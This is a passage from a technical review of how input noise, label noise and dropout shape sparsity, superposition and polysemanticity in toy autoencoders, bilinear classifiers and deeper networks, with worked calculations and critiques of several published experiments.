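Everything after rᵢ² comes from the noise. The term with E[ηⱼ] depends on the margin, which is a neuron's distance from the point where its ReLU switches on. A ReLU cuts off noise on only one side, so noise raises a neuron's average activation. If the noise reaching the neuron has standard deviation τ, the rise is 0.40τ when the neuron is exactly at its threshold, 0.08τ when it is τ away, and less than 0.01τ when it is 2τ away. Bricken and colleagues conclude that noise pushes neurons to be either clearly on or clearly off. The formula only partly supports this, because rᵢDᵢⱼ can have either sign, so the rise reduces the error for some neurons.

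The term with E[ηⱼ²] favours sparsity because it is about τ² for a neuron far above its threshold, τ²/2 at the threshold and almost zero far below it. The same is true of the outputs of the toy autoencoder. Neurons should therefore stay off unless they are needed.

The last term favours specialization. When two neurons are both on, E[ηⱼηₖ] equals σ² times the dot product of their encoder vectors. If the neurons read the same pixels and write to the same outputs, their errors add up. This does not happen if they read different parts of the image or fire on different images.

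The trained networks largely matched these predictions. The more noise Bricken and colleagues added, the fewer neurons were active on each image. The neurons' biases all converged to a similar negative value, and replacing them with one shared bias gave nearly the same accuracy and sparsity. In networks trained on pixels, many neurons came to detect edges at a particular place and angle, or small spots with a contrasting surround. Both kinds of neuron resemble cells in animal visual systems.

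Several controls suggest that noise and the one-sided activation function cause the sparsity:

- The effect appeared in five versions of four image datasets, with Gaussian and Laplace noise, and with 100 to 100,000 neurons.
- It generally appeared with activation functions that are flat on one side only (ReLU, GELU and ELU), but not with sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out on both sides.
- An older approximation treats weak noise as a penalty on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Training with that penalty instead of noise produced neither sparse activity nor edge detectors.

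Networks also stayed sparse after the noise was removed. Bricken and colleagues trained small GPT-2 language models with three blocks and added noise before the MLP layer in each block. They stopped adding noise after 200,000 steps and continued training to 1.7 million steps.

| Noise σ during early training | Active neurons, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
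| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 42.0% |

None of these language models had dead neurons, which do not fire on any input and make a network look sparse when it is really just smaller. In the autoencoders, dead neurons appeared if training with Adam continued long after the loss had levelled off, and in one case about 92% of neurons died. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, dead neurons accounted for the sparsity, and validation accuracy fell from 82% to roughly 62% even after the noise was gone.

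### Sparse firing and shared neurons

Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training could remove polysemanticity, but they didn't test this. A neuron that rarely fires can still be polysemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each occurring in 1% of inputs, fires about 2% of the time, while a neuron that responds only to one feature occurring in 10% of inputs fires five times as often. To tell whether a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher has to check what it responds to.

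The evidence for specialization is also mostly visual. Bricken and colleagues confirmed that noise causes less correlated errors in networks trained with more noise. But when they tried to measure how specialized the weights were, using cosine similarity and two norms, none of the measures matched what they saw. The random-looking weights of networks trained without noise scored higher than the clear edge detectors.

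Input noise may also reduce redundancy. In a forum post about loss functions for toy models, Linda and Phil describe a network that Linda trained to hold more small circuits than it had neurons. As she expected, adding noise to the input made each circuit use fewer neurons, which lets less noise reach the output. The network used almost as few neurons per circuit as it could. She had expected it to use more than that, because circuits that share neurons are easier to tell apart when each one uses several. The post gives no numbers for this experiment, so it is only weak evidence, though it fits Bricken and colleagues' account, in which combining more neurons improves a reconstruction but also lets in more noise.

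### Noise in bilinear networks

In a bilinear layer, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. There is no ReLU, so researchers can study the computation directly from the weights. For an image classifier with one such layer, the score for a digit can be written as

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

where the matrix Q comes from the weights, the vᵢ are its eigenvectors and the λᵢ its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern that can be displayed as an image, and its eigenvalue gives how strongly that pattern counts for or against the digit.

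Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained classifiers of this kind on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without regularization, the top eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels. With Gaussian noise added to the input, they looked more like digits. Adding more noise left fewer large eigenvalues, which means the classifier relied on fewer patterns for each digit.

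The calculation for the toy autoencoder suggests why the outlying pixels disappear. A pixel near the edge of the image is effectively a rare feature. A weight on that pixel helps only on the few images that use it but lets in noise on every image, and the harm from the noise outweighs the benefit.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, added noise to the input of every layer and compared this with weight decay. Noise alone removed the large weights around the edge of the image and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay alone smoothed out fine speckle but lowered accuracy. Using both gave the cleanest patterns and the same accuracy as no regularization. The paper set the noise at a third of the standard deviation of each layer's input. If this is recalculated as the activations change during training, the network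 can't reduce the effect of the noise by enlarging them.

These results show that noise can make weights easier to read on simple image tasks, as judged by eye, but not that it reduces polysemanticity. An eigenvector is usually a mixture of neurons, so we can't infer anything about single neurons from a clean eigenvector. The eigenvectors can also be polysemantic. Because the formula squares vᵢ·x, a pattern and its negative produce the same score, and Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched 1s with different slants. They expect more of this polysemanticity in language models, where inputs are sparser.

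### Label and gradient noise

Noise on the training targets has no effect on which weights are best, provided that it averages zero and is unrelated to the input. If the target is x + δ instead of x, the expected squared error is

E‖x − x'‖² + E‖δ‖²

and the second part doesn't depend on the weights. Label noise can therefore affect superposition only by changing the path that training takes. It disturbs each weight's gradient in proportion to how strongly the output depends on that weight. This shakes a network most when its output is sensitive to its weights, and over many steps training can drift towards less sensitive solutions.

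Gradients are also noisy without added noise, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. Bricken and colleagues cite *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, a 2022 paper by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, as evidence that this batch noise can have the same effect as label noise. According to Bricken and colleagues, it can make activations sparser when the step size is very large and the training loss stays on a plateau for a long time. In their own experiments without input noise, changing the batch size or step size of plain gradient descent did not affect sparsity. As with input noise, sparser activations would not by themselves mean that neurons had become less polysemantic.

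Once Bricken and colleagues added input noise, batch size and step size did affect how sparse the network became. On the 256-number image summaries, large batches or small steps left about half the neurons active, with the same training loss as the sparse networks. They suggest that the noise averages out over a large batch. This seems to conflict with their derivation, because the three noise terms in the loss are already averages and larger batches only estimate them more precisely. It seems more likely that the noisy loss has both sparse and dense solutions on this easy dataset, and that the randomness of the updates affects which one training reaches. On raw pixels, the network became sparse even with small steps and all 50,000 images in one batch.

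### The dispute over compressed computation

The result for label noise holds only if the noise is unrelated to the input. A recent dispute about computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, shows what can happen when the noise is related to the input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, which took values between −1 and 1. They called the task compressed computation. The simplest strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so this strategy has a loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, as if it were computing all the functions with shared neurons. They had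 some doubt about this interpretation because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network first mapped the 100 inputs to random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. Random directions overlap slightly, so each input leaked into the outputs for the others, and the neurons had to correct the leak as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues proved that this is the same as training the neurons alone on the target

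y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs. They call the mixing noise, but M is fixed throughout training, so the network can learn it.

When they set M to zero, the network did no better on sparse inputs than the simple strategy. When they filled M with random numbers of standard deviation σ, the loss fell almost linearly as σ increased, reached its lowest point near 0.03, and then rose. Bhagat and colleagues also trained a network with mixing and then continued its training without it. The loss immediately returned to at least the level of the simple strategy, which is evidence against Braun and colleagues' idea that the residual connection might merely help training find a good solution.

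For positive inputs, the neurons have to reproduce (I + M)x, where I is the identity matrix, using only 50 dimensions. Without mixing, all 100 directions are equally important and the network misses half of them. Mixing makes some directions larger and others smaller, so the network can reach a lower loss by concentrating on the 50 largest. If M is a random symmetric matrix and the neurons ignore negative inputs, a rough calculation gives a lowest loss of 0.063 at σ = 0.028, close to the measured values. In line with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' weights lay mostly within the top 50 directions. However, the calculation ignores some of the limits that a ReLU places on the weights, and Bhagat and colleagues say they haven't fully worked out the mechanism. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

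A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), did produce computation in superposition, without any mixing. It removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This loss penalizes large errors so heavily that ignoring half the inputs is a poor strategy. Shi and colleagues report that the network learned all 100 functions about equally well, though its outputs were only about 81% as steep as they should be. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, so the features were both redundant and in superposition. With squared error, the same network went back to computing half the functions.

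Linda and Phil's calculations help explain why sharing neurons does so little to reduce squared error. Suppose exactly one of three features is active at a time, with value 1, and a linear decoder has to reconstruct them from two neurons. Representing two features perfectly and ignoring the third gives an expected error of 1/3. Arranging all three in a triangle, with the best scaling, gives outputs of 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the other two. The three squared errors are 1/9 each, so the total is also 1/3. A ReLU on the output removes the negative values, which lowers the triangle's error. This is why the toy autoencoder can favour superposition under squared error.

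When the loss is this evenly balanced, even weak noise can lead the network to use fewer neurons per feature, which may be what happened in Linda's experiment. An experiment in which noise removes superposition is therefore much more informative if the loss favours superposition without the noise.

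## Dropout in the toy autoencoder

Dropout is also noise in the hidden layer, but its size depends on the activation it disturbs. Dropout leaves a neuron at zero unchanged, so it causes no error on an input with no active features, whereas additive noise disturbs every input. When a feature is active, dropout disrupts the signal in each neuron that carries it, which also causes errors in the outputs of the other features that use those neurons. The error therefore grows with the number of features that share the layer.

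### The price of a crowded layer

The random factor that dropout applies to each hidden activation hₖ, either 0 or 1/(1 − p), averages 1 and has variance

r = p/(1 − p)

This is 0.18 at a dropout rate of 0.15, 0.67 at 0.4 and 1 at 0.5.

Leave out the ReLU for now. Output i is the sum of Wₖᵢhₖ over all neurons k, so dropout gives it a variance of r Σₖ Wₖᵢ²hₖ². Over all outputs, the expected squared error is

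r Σₖ ρₖhₖ²

where ρₖ is the sum of neuron k's squared weights. Suppose every neuron has the same ρₖ, which is then ‖W‖²_F/m, and a single feature is active with size 1 and strength a = 1. The error becomes

r‖W‖²_F/m

If the layer holds N features at full strength, this error is rN/m. With two neurons, the error each time a feature is active is r for two stored features, 2r for four and 2.5r for five. Each stored feature increases the error from all the others, because it adds an output that dropout can disturb when they are active. If features are rarely active together, the average error over all inputs is rqs‖W‖⁴_F/m, so doubling the number of stored features quadruples it.

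Weight decay and additive noise penalize a feature by the same amount no matter how rarely it occurs. With dropout, both the benefit of a feature and the damage to it scale with its frequency q. If all features are equally common, q cancels out, so there is no frequency below which dropout removes them. When frequencies differ, rare features do somewhat worse because damage from the common ones leaks into their outputs. A ReLU with a negative bias can block part of this leak.

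The network can still lower its error by weakening its features. Ignoring interference, the best strength for N equally important features is

a = 1/(1 + rN/m)

With one feature per neuron this is exactly 1 − p.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) proved in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* that training a linear autoencoder with dropout amounts to minimizing the ordinary loss plus r Σₖ ρₖ², if the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. All neurons have the same ρₖ at every optimum, and some rotation of the hidden layer can always make them equal. For one feature and two neurons, the optimum gives both neurons equal weight, which puts the feature at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, as far from alignment as possible. Dropout therefore breaks the rotation symmetry of the toy autoencoder but doesn't necessarily align features with neurons.

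Mianjy and colleagues also showed that, with separate encoder and decoder matrices, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the dropout penalty unchanged. The network therefore can't use this rescaling to reduce the effect of dropout, as it can with additive noise.

### Two neurons by hand

Without a ReLU, two features at right angles give the same loss in every orientation, because both neurons always have the same total weight. With a ReLU, the loss depends on orientation. An example is two features at full strength with zero bias, where one feature is active with size 1.

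If each feature has its own neuron, the active feature's output is 0 or 1/(1 − p) and the other output stays at zero. The expected squared error is r.

Rotating the code by 45 degrees points feature 1 along (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 along (−0.71, 0.71). Feature 1 is active and p is 0.5, so surviving activations double and all four dropout outcomes are equally likely.

| Surviving neurons | Output 1 | Output 2 | Squared error |
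|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 only | 1 | 0 (−1 before the ReLU) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rotated code's average error is 0.75, against 1 for the aligned code. At any dropout rate, the rotated code's error is 0.75r. Two thirds of that error is in the active feature's own output, which varies less because it averages two neurons. The error from leakage into the other output would be just as large without the ReLU, which removes half of it.

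Adding two features that point opposite to the first two cancels this advantage. When only neuron 1 survives, the leak that the ReLU removed from output 2 now appears in the output of feature 2's opposite. The loss for four features in opposite pairs is therefore r at every angle.

That tie holds only while one feature is active at a time. If two features from different pairs are active with sizes x > y, and all strengths are 1 − p, the rotated code's error is lower by p(1 − p)y(x − y). With p = 0.4, x = 1 and y = 0.5, the error is 0.44 for the rotated code and 0.50 for the aligned one. In these calculations, dropout never favours aligning features with neurons and sometimes favours not aligning them.

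The same approach gives a rough estimate of how many features two neurons should hold. Suppose five features are equally common and equally important, are never active together, and have zero bias. The table gives the total expected error, in units of qs, for four codes, each at the common strength that minimizes its error. Each ignored feature adds 1 to the error.

| Code | Features held | No dropout | p = 0.15 | p = 0.4 |
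|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | 2 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.80 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 2 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.67 |
| Opposite pairs | 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 2.53 |

The pentagon stays ahead throughout, but its lead over opposite pairs shrinks from 20% to less than 3%. Dropout hurts the pentagon because of its positive overlaps, which the ReLU can't remove. When the lead is that small, factors the calculation leaves out, such as learned biases, features that coincide or unequal importance, could determine which code does better.

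### How many features the trained networks held

Two people trained the toy autoencoder with dropout on its hidden layer and posted their results online in 2023. One, in a hackathon project, mainly studied how many features the network holds, while the other studied the directions of the features.

The hackathon project started with five features of unequal importance and two neurons. Without dropout, the network represented all five as a pentagon when features were sparsest. With a dropout rate of 0.4, it still represented more features as they became sparser, but it arranged them in opposite pairs at most and never represented all five. In networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, dropout again reduced superposition when features were sparse, and the change from representing few features to representing many was much more gradual.

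This fits the small margin in the table. Elhage and colleagues had already found that the pentagon can lose its advantage without any dropout. With a common baseline frequency of 5%, they made one feature rarer than the other four, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer, two opposite pairs had a lower loss than the pentagon. Gradient descent also tends to get stuck in one arrangement, so dropout may change which arrangement is best, which one training reaches, or both.

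The networks with dropout also reconstructed their inputs worse. At a dropout rate of 0.15, both the reconstruction error and the amount of superposition were between their values at 0.4 and without dropout. More training didn't close the gap.

To test whether undertraining could explain the lower superposition, the author trained a network without dropout only until it performed as well as the one with dropout. The network without dropout still had much more superposition, so undertraining is an unlikely explanation, although two networks can reach the same loss with different kinds of error.

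Reconstruction is worse partly because features are weakened. A feature held at strength 1 − p = 0.6 comes out 40% too small when dropout is off, which gives a squared error of 0.16 for a feature of size 1. Multiplying the decoder weights by 1/(1 − p) after training would correct this without changing how the hidden layer stores features.

### Extra overlap among dense features

When features were always active and differed in importance, networks with dropout instead represented some of the less important features weakly, which added a little overlap. The author suggested that dropout weakens the main features and makes the network rely more on its biases, so that overlap does less harm. The effect also appeared in a linear model, so the ReLU isn't the cause.

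Another possible reason is that dense features have a high average value. Suppose a neuron represents a feature x₁ that is always active and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The neuron's activation averages 1/2, and dropout disturbs that constant part along with the useful variation. The output bias can't correct this because it is added after dropout.

The network can lower the neuron's average activation by subtracting some of another feature. If it gives x₂ a weight of −0.3 on the same neuron, the mean squared activation drops from 0.33 to 0.21. At p = 0.4, with no ReLU and the best biases, the combined expected error for the two features falls from 0.31 to 0.24. Without dropout, the same change slightly raises the error.

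This explains why the extra overlap appears when features are dense, since the average activation is close to zero when they are sparse. It doesn't explain why the author saw it only for features of unequal importance, because the calculation favors overlap between equally important features too. Equally important dense features can occupy almost any direction even without dropout, so extra overlap among them may be harder to notice.

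### Which way the features point

The second experiment investigated a problem from Neel Nanda's list for newcomers to interpretability, *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*. Nanda asked whether dropout creates a privileged basis in the toy autoencoder, whether the geometric arrangements persist, and whether features become more or less aligned with neurons.

The experimenter trained many two-neuron networks on equally important features, each active in 20% of inputs, and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each network. Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. At low dropout rates, they lay away from the neuron axes, and above about 50% they clustered on the axes. In networks with more neurons, high dropout rates also aligned feature vectors with the axes when features were sparse. The effect largely disappeared when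 features were dense, and the experimenter could not explain why.

The results at low rates agree with the two-neuron calculations, in which a rotated code has the same loss as an axis-aligned one or a lower loss. However, choosing the longest vector could exaggerate how much features avoid the axes. A feature at 45 degrees has less noise in its own output than one on an axis, so training can keep its vector longer. In a network whose features point in several directions, the longest vector might therefore lie away from the axes even if the arrangement as a whole had no preferred orientation.

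Alignment at high rates is harder to explain, because nothing in the calculations favours it. It could come from learned biases, from having more than two or four features, or from the path gradient descent takes. At high dropout rates, both neurons are also rarely active together (on 16% of training steps at p = 0.6), so the network mostly learns from steps with at most one active neuron. This may favour neurons whose output makes sense on its own, but under squared error, a half-correct output from a rotated code is not obviously worse than an output from an aligned code that is either right or missing entirely.

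In the hackathon project, features aligned with neurons at a dropout rate of 0.4, below the rate of about 0.5 needed in the orientation experiment. The setups differ in ways that could matter. Some features in the hackathon networks were more important than others, which could favour particular orientations, and the author judged alignment from plots of the learned weights rather than from a large sample of directions. Neither experiment shows a precise rate at which alignment begins.

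A reader of the orientation experiment reported that the kurtosis of the hidden activations rose with the dropout rate. Alignment would raise kurtosis, but so would having fewer features per neuron. Dropout can also raise it directly. If an activation averages zero, randomly setting it to zero with probability p and rescaling it multiplies its kurtosis by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, a Gaussian activation would have a kurtosis of 6 instead of 3 without any change in the weights. Measuring kurtosis with dropout switched off avoids this direct effect.

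### Does spreading a feature expose it to damage?

The hackathon project proposed that dropout reduces superposition because features in superposition use several neurons. If a feature depends on k neurons and the dropout rate is p, the chance that none of them is dropped is (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.4, that is 60% for one neuron, 36% for two and 13% for four. The write-up of the orientation experiment also describes the idea as intuitive.

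The probabilities are right, but squared error also depends on the size of the damage. If k neurons carry a feature equally, with a total strength of 1, the variance of its own output is r/k. At p = 0.4, this variance falls from 0.67 for one neuron to 0.33 for two and 0.17 for four. The chance of losing the feature completely falls from 40% to 16% and then to less than 3%. Spreading a feature across neurons therefore lowers the squared error in its own output, even though the feature is almost always slightly damaged instead of being either intact or gone.

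With a linear readout, spreading a feature across more neurons reduces the error in its own output but increases leakage into the other outputs by the same amount, so the total error remains rN/m. That total depends on how many features share the layer, not on how many neurons carry each one. Dropout therefore discourages packing in more features mainly because damage leaks between them, and the chance of escaping damage altogether has little effect.

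In a wide layer, a nonlinear readout can remove most of this leakage. Suppose 100 neurons hold 100 features at right angles, and every neuron carries part of every feature with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. At p = 0.5, one active feature of size 1 gives each of the other 99 outputs an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With zero biases, the total error is about 0.5. Biases of −0.2 block nearly all the leaks and lower the total to about 0.06, although they also make the active feature's output too small. With one feature per neuron, the error is 1 at full strength and 0.5 at best. The two-neuron example therefore understates how much dropout can favour redundancy, which makes the alignment seen in larger networks at high dropout rates more puzzling.

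More features than neurons also means interference, which dropout amplifies. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied how many features the toy autoencoder represents without dropout. In a network with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average, narrow layers represented some features at substantial strength and almost ignored the rest. As the layer widened, the represented share rose continuously until it included every feature. In their approximation, the width needed for this is proportional to

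Ē log(n/Ē)

where Ē is the average number of active features. Below that width, interference makes some features cost more than they are worth.

When features have random directions, interference adds an error to each output with variance proportional to Ē/m. Dropout adds r times that variance, so the total is proportional to Ē/((1 − p)m). In this respect, a layer of m neurons with dropout behaves like a layer of (1 − p)m neurons without it, which is also the average number that survive each step. Dropout should therefore multiply the width needed to represent every feature by 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.5 a network would need twice as many neurons.

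This extension of Guo and colleagues' result is a calculation, and their networks had no dropout. It predicts that dropout removes features from a layer close to its limit but not from one well below it. The hackathon networks, with 5 neurons, are too small to test this, because directions in such a small layer are far from random and losing a single neuron changes the code drastically.

### Weaker features that look like fewer features

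Both experimenters plotted the number of dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖²_F, and read higher values as less superposition. In the hackathon project, dropout raised this ratio for sparse features. In the orientation experiment, dropout mostly raised it too, but a low dropout rate reduced it at some sparsity levels.

This ratio also rises when features weaken, and dropout directly favors weaker features. For opposite pairs in two neurons, the best strength in the calculation above is 1 − p. The ratio is 0.5 at full strength, but it rises to 0.59 at p = 0.15 and 0.83 at p = 0.4. Read as a feature count, the ratio at p = 0.4 would imply that the two neurons hold 2.4 features, when they hold four. With one feature per neuron, the ratio reaches 1.67 at p = 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the network had left part of its space unused.

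It also stops distinguishing the two arrangements of most interest, the pentagon and opposite pairs. At p = 0.4, the best pentagon in the calculation has a strength of 0.49, which gives a ratio of 0.81, while opposite pairs give 0.83. Changing from a pentagon to pairs would therefore barely affect the ratio, whereas shrinking alone could produce most of the reported increase. The calculation assumes zero bias, so trained networks may shrink their features by a different amount.

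The ratio can also err in the other direction. When dense features differ in importance, many weak ones can together add enough squared weight to lower it. The hackathon project reported that dropout lowered the ratio for dense features, which didn't match the individual feature norms, and tentatively attributed the mismatch to partly represented features.

The claim that dropout prevents the pentagon doesn't depend on this measure, because the learned directions show that the network never represented all five features. For the 20-feature networks, plots of individual norms and overlaps also support a real reduction in superposition. The size of that reduction is much less certain, and so is the claim in the orientation experiment, which relies more on the ratio.

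Guo and colleagues use a count that is less sensitive to shrinking:

(Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

Multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves this count unchanged. Four features in opposite pairs count as 4 whether their strength is 1 or 0.6, and five features in a pentagon count as 5. When features differ in strength, the weaker ones count only partly. Two at full strength and three at 0.2 count as about 3.2, so a researcher would still need to check the individual norms. Neither this count nor the ratio shows whether the network can decode the features it holds.

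Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated. *Understanding neurons*, part of a public tracker for Nanda's problems, lists one post on the dropout question and one person who signed up to work on it in April 2023. In the closest later test, Bereska and colleagues used networks trained to compute the parity of groups of bits rather than to reconstruct their input. Their count of effective features, based on an SAE rather than weight norms, fell by up to half as they increased dropout.

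## Dropout and redundant coding in deeper networks

Engineers often apply dropout to several layers of a network. Information erased at one layer is missing from every later layer, so more is lost with depth unless each layer corrects the errors before passing its signal on. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that this pushes deep networks to store features redundantly, and that redundancy makes neurons devoted to a single feature less likely.

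### Losses that compound with depth

Marshall and Kirchner treat each layer as a communication channel. Let C be the most information a layer can carry without dropout, and let D be the dropout rate (the p of the toy calculations). If the layer stores each piece of information in only one place, dropout erases a fraction D of it. The next dropout layer erases a fraction D of the rest, and after N layers the capacity is

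C(1 − D)^N

If each layer can instead reconstruct what is missing, the capacity stays near

C(1 − D)

however deep the network is. With D = 0.2 and five dropout layers, that is 0.33C without error correction and 0.8C with it. With a single dropout layer the two formulas agree, so the advantage comes entirely from depth.

The proof in the paper covers only one dropout layer. The extension to many layers relies on a known result about chains of channels that erase symbols at random. In *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*, Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi describe relays that decode the message and re-encode it at every link. A chain of these relays can carry as much information as its lowest-capacity link, whereas relays that only forward what they receive generally carry less.

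This holds for very long messages, but *Upper Bound Scalability on Achievable Rates of Batched Codes for Line Networks* (2020) proves that if the relays work on blocks of fixed length, the rate still falls exponentially with the number of links, because each link has some chance of erasing a whole block. A network layer also has a fixed width, so its capacity can't stay exactly constant with depth, but it can decline very slowly.

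### Why efficient protection mixes features

The simplest protection is to copy a feature onto k neurons. Dropout then erases it completely with probability Dᵏ per layer. At D = 0.2, a feature on one neuron has a 33% chance of surviving five layers, a feature on two neurons 82%, and a feature on four neurons 99%. (This assumes that each layer restores all the copies from whichever ones remain.)

Giving each feature private copies keeps neurons from becoming polysemantic, but it leaves room for fewer features. With two copies per feature, a layer holds half as many features, and 82% of those survive five layers, so it delivers 0.41C. With four copies, it delivers only 0.25C, less than the 0.33C of a layer with no protection.

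Getting closer to 0.8C requires neurons that each provide redundancy for several features. Suppose three neurons carry x, y and x + y. If dropout removes the neuron for x, the next layer can recover x by subtracting y from the sum. Any two of the three neurons are enough to recover both features, whereas duplicating each feature separately would take four neurons to survive the loss of any one. The drawback is that the x + y neuron responds to both features.

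The next layer also needs information about which neuron is missing, but a dropped neuron outputs zero, just like an inactive one. If only y is active and dropout removes its neuron, the three outputs are 0, 0 and y. The outputs would be the same if only x were active, at the same strength, and dropout removed its neuron.

Using all three neurons for both features solves this problem. If the neurons output x + y, x + 2y and x + 3y, and neither feature is ever negative, every neuron is on whenever either feature is active. If only one neuron outputs zero, dropout must have removed it. Any two outputs still determine both features, but all three neurons are now polysemantic.

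Marshall and Kirchner's proof avoids the ambiguity by using a code in which no neuron outputs zero on its own. This code suits neurons with many possible values, but ReLU neurons that carry single sparse features are at zero most of the time. For a neuron that is either on or off, the standard formula for such a channel gives at most 0.62 bits at D = 0.2, while C(1 − D) gives 0.8 bits.

These examples show why sharing neurons between features could help a network under dropout, provided that the network is deep and short of neurons. They don't show that training finds such codes. Decoding also requires its own neurons, because the next layer has to respond differently depending on which neurons were dropped.

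### Redundancy in an image autoencoder

To see what training does, Marshall and Kirchner started from ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They replaced its last layer with layers that compress each image to 256 numbers, added a decoder, and trained the result on CIFAR-10 as a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its compressed code. They repeated this at dropout rates of up to 80%.

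Marshall and Kirchner measured redundancy using the spectrum of a layer's activations, which is the variance along each principal component, ranked from largest to smallest. In a highly redundant layer, a few components hold most of the variance, so the variance falls steeply with rank. They fitted a power law to ranks 10 to 50, with the variance at rank i proportional to i^α. A more negative α means a steeper fall. At α = −1, the 50th component has a fifth of the variance of the 10th.

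Higher dropout rates generally made α more negative. At 20% dropout, α stayed close to −1. In the middle and late layers, the spectrum also looked less like a power law and more like a step, especially at the higher of the two dropout rates Marshall and Kirchner compared. A perfect linear error-correcting code would produce a sharp step, with the variance spread evenly over the directions in use and none in the others. The measured steps were softer, and Marshall and Kirchner suspect the networks had learned a code that isn't entirely linear.

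To test how smoothly the activations changed, they also showed each network a dot moving in a circle, projected the activations onto three random directions, and computed the "action" of the resulting path, which is half its squared speed summed over time. Networks with more dropout had lower action, and random projections of their activations explained more of the variance in the input. The action is weaker evidence than the spectrum because it depends on scale. Halving every activation cuts the action to a quarter without making the path smoother.

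In a separate experiment, Marshall and Kirchner tested error correction directly by training a very deep network to pass part of its input through many dropout layers. They used another network to estimate the mutual information between the input and each layer, which is how much the layer's activations reveal about the input. After training, this information no longer decayed exponentially with depth, so gradient descent can learn some form of error correction. However, they designed the task so that no information would survive without error correction, and training on an ordinary task may favor it much less.

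None of these experiments measured polysemanticity. The spectrum can't detect it, because rotating a layer turns single-feature neurons into mixed ones without changing any variance in the spectrum. Measuring it would have required examining individual neurons and counting the unrelated features each one responds to.

The spectrum also can't fully distinguish redundancy from a loss of features. If a layer of 100 neurons carries 25 equally strong features, each on its own four neurons, it has equal variance in 25 directions and none in the other 75. A layer with 25 single-feature neurons and 75 dead ones has the same spectrum. Deleting neurons would distinguish the two layers, because a feature copied across four neurons would survive the loss of one, while a feature carried by a single neuron wouldn't.

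*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to language models, cites Marshall and Kirchner for the view that polysemantic codes favour redundancy and that this redundancy makes a model robust to dropout. Marshall and Kirchner's theory supports both claims, but their experiments support only the first.

### Copies of whole neurons

Zhang and Xu (2022) offer more direct evidence of copying in *Implicit regularization of dropout* by examining the weights of individual neurons. They showed that dropout on the last hidden layer of a network with one output adds a penalty to the average squared error. For each input, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the neurons' squared contributions to the output.

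This penalty favours neurons that do the same thing. As in the toy autoencoder, splitting a contribution equally among k neurons reduces the penalty to 1/k of its value for a single neuron. Neurons whose contributions cancel increase the penalty without changing the output.

In one experiment, Zhang and Xu fitted a curve to a few points using networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, choosing starting weights from which neurons normally change little during training. Without dropout, the neurons stayed close to their random starting weights. With dropout, their weight vectors aligned along a few directions, so many neurons became copies of one another, differing only in scale. The neurons also aligned when a network was first trained without dropout and the penalty was then added. They did not align when a network was trained without dropout on batches of two examples, which also makes the gradient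 noisy.

They also counted distinct neurons in ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10, treating neurons with nearly parallel weight vectors as one. The network with dropout tended to have fewer distinct neurons in the layers they examined.

Both networks in the curve-fitting experiment fitted the training points well, so a failure to learn does not explain why the one with dropout had fewer distinct neurons. This kind of redundancy adds no polysemanticity, because a copy of a neuron responds to the same features as the original. The task was also so simple that 1,000 neurons were more than enough to hold copies without features having to share neurons, whereas the argument for sharing applies when neurons are scarce.

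### Fewer effective features in parity networks

Bereska and colleagues measured the number of features directly, using effective features computed from an SAE. Their networks had to solve three small tasks. Each input contained 12 bits, four for each task, and three values that indicated which task was active. The network had to report the parity of the active task's four bits, meaning whether the number of 1s was odd or even.

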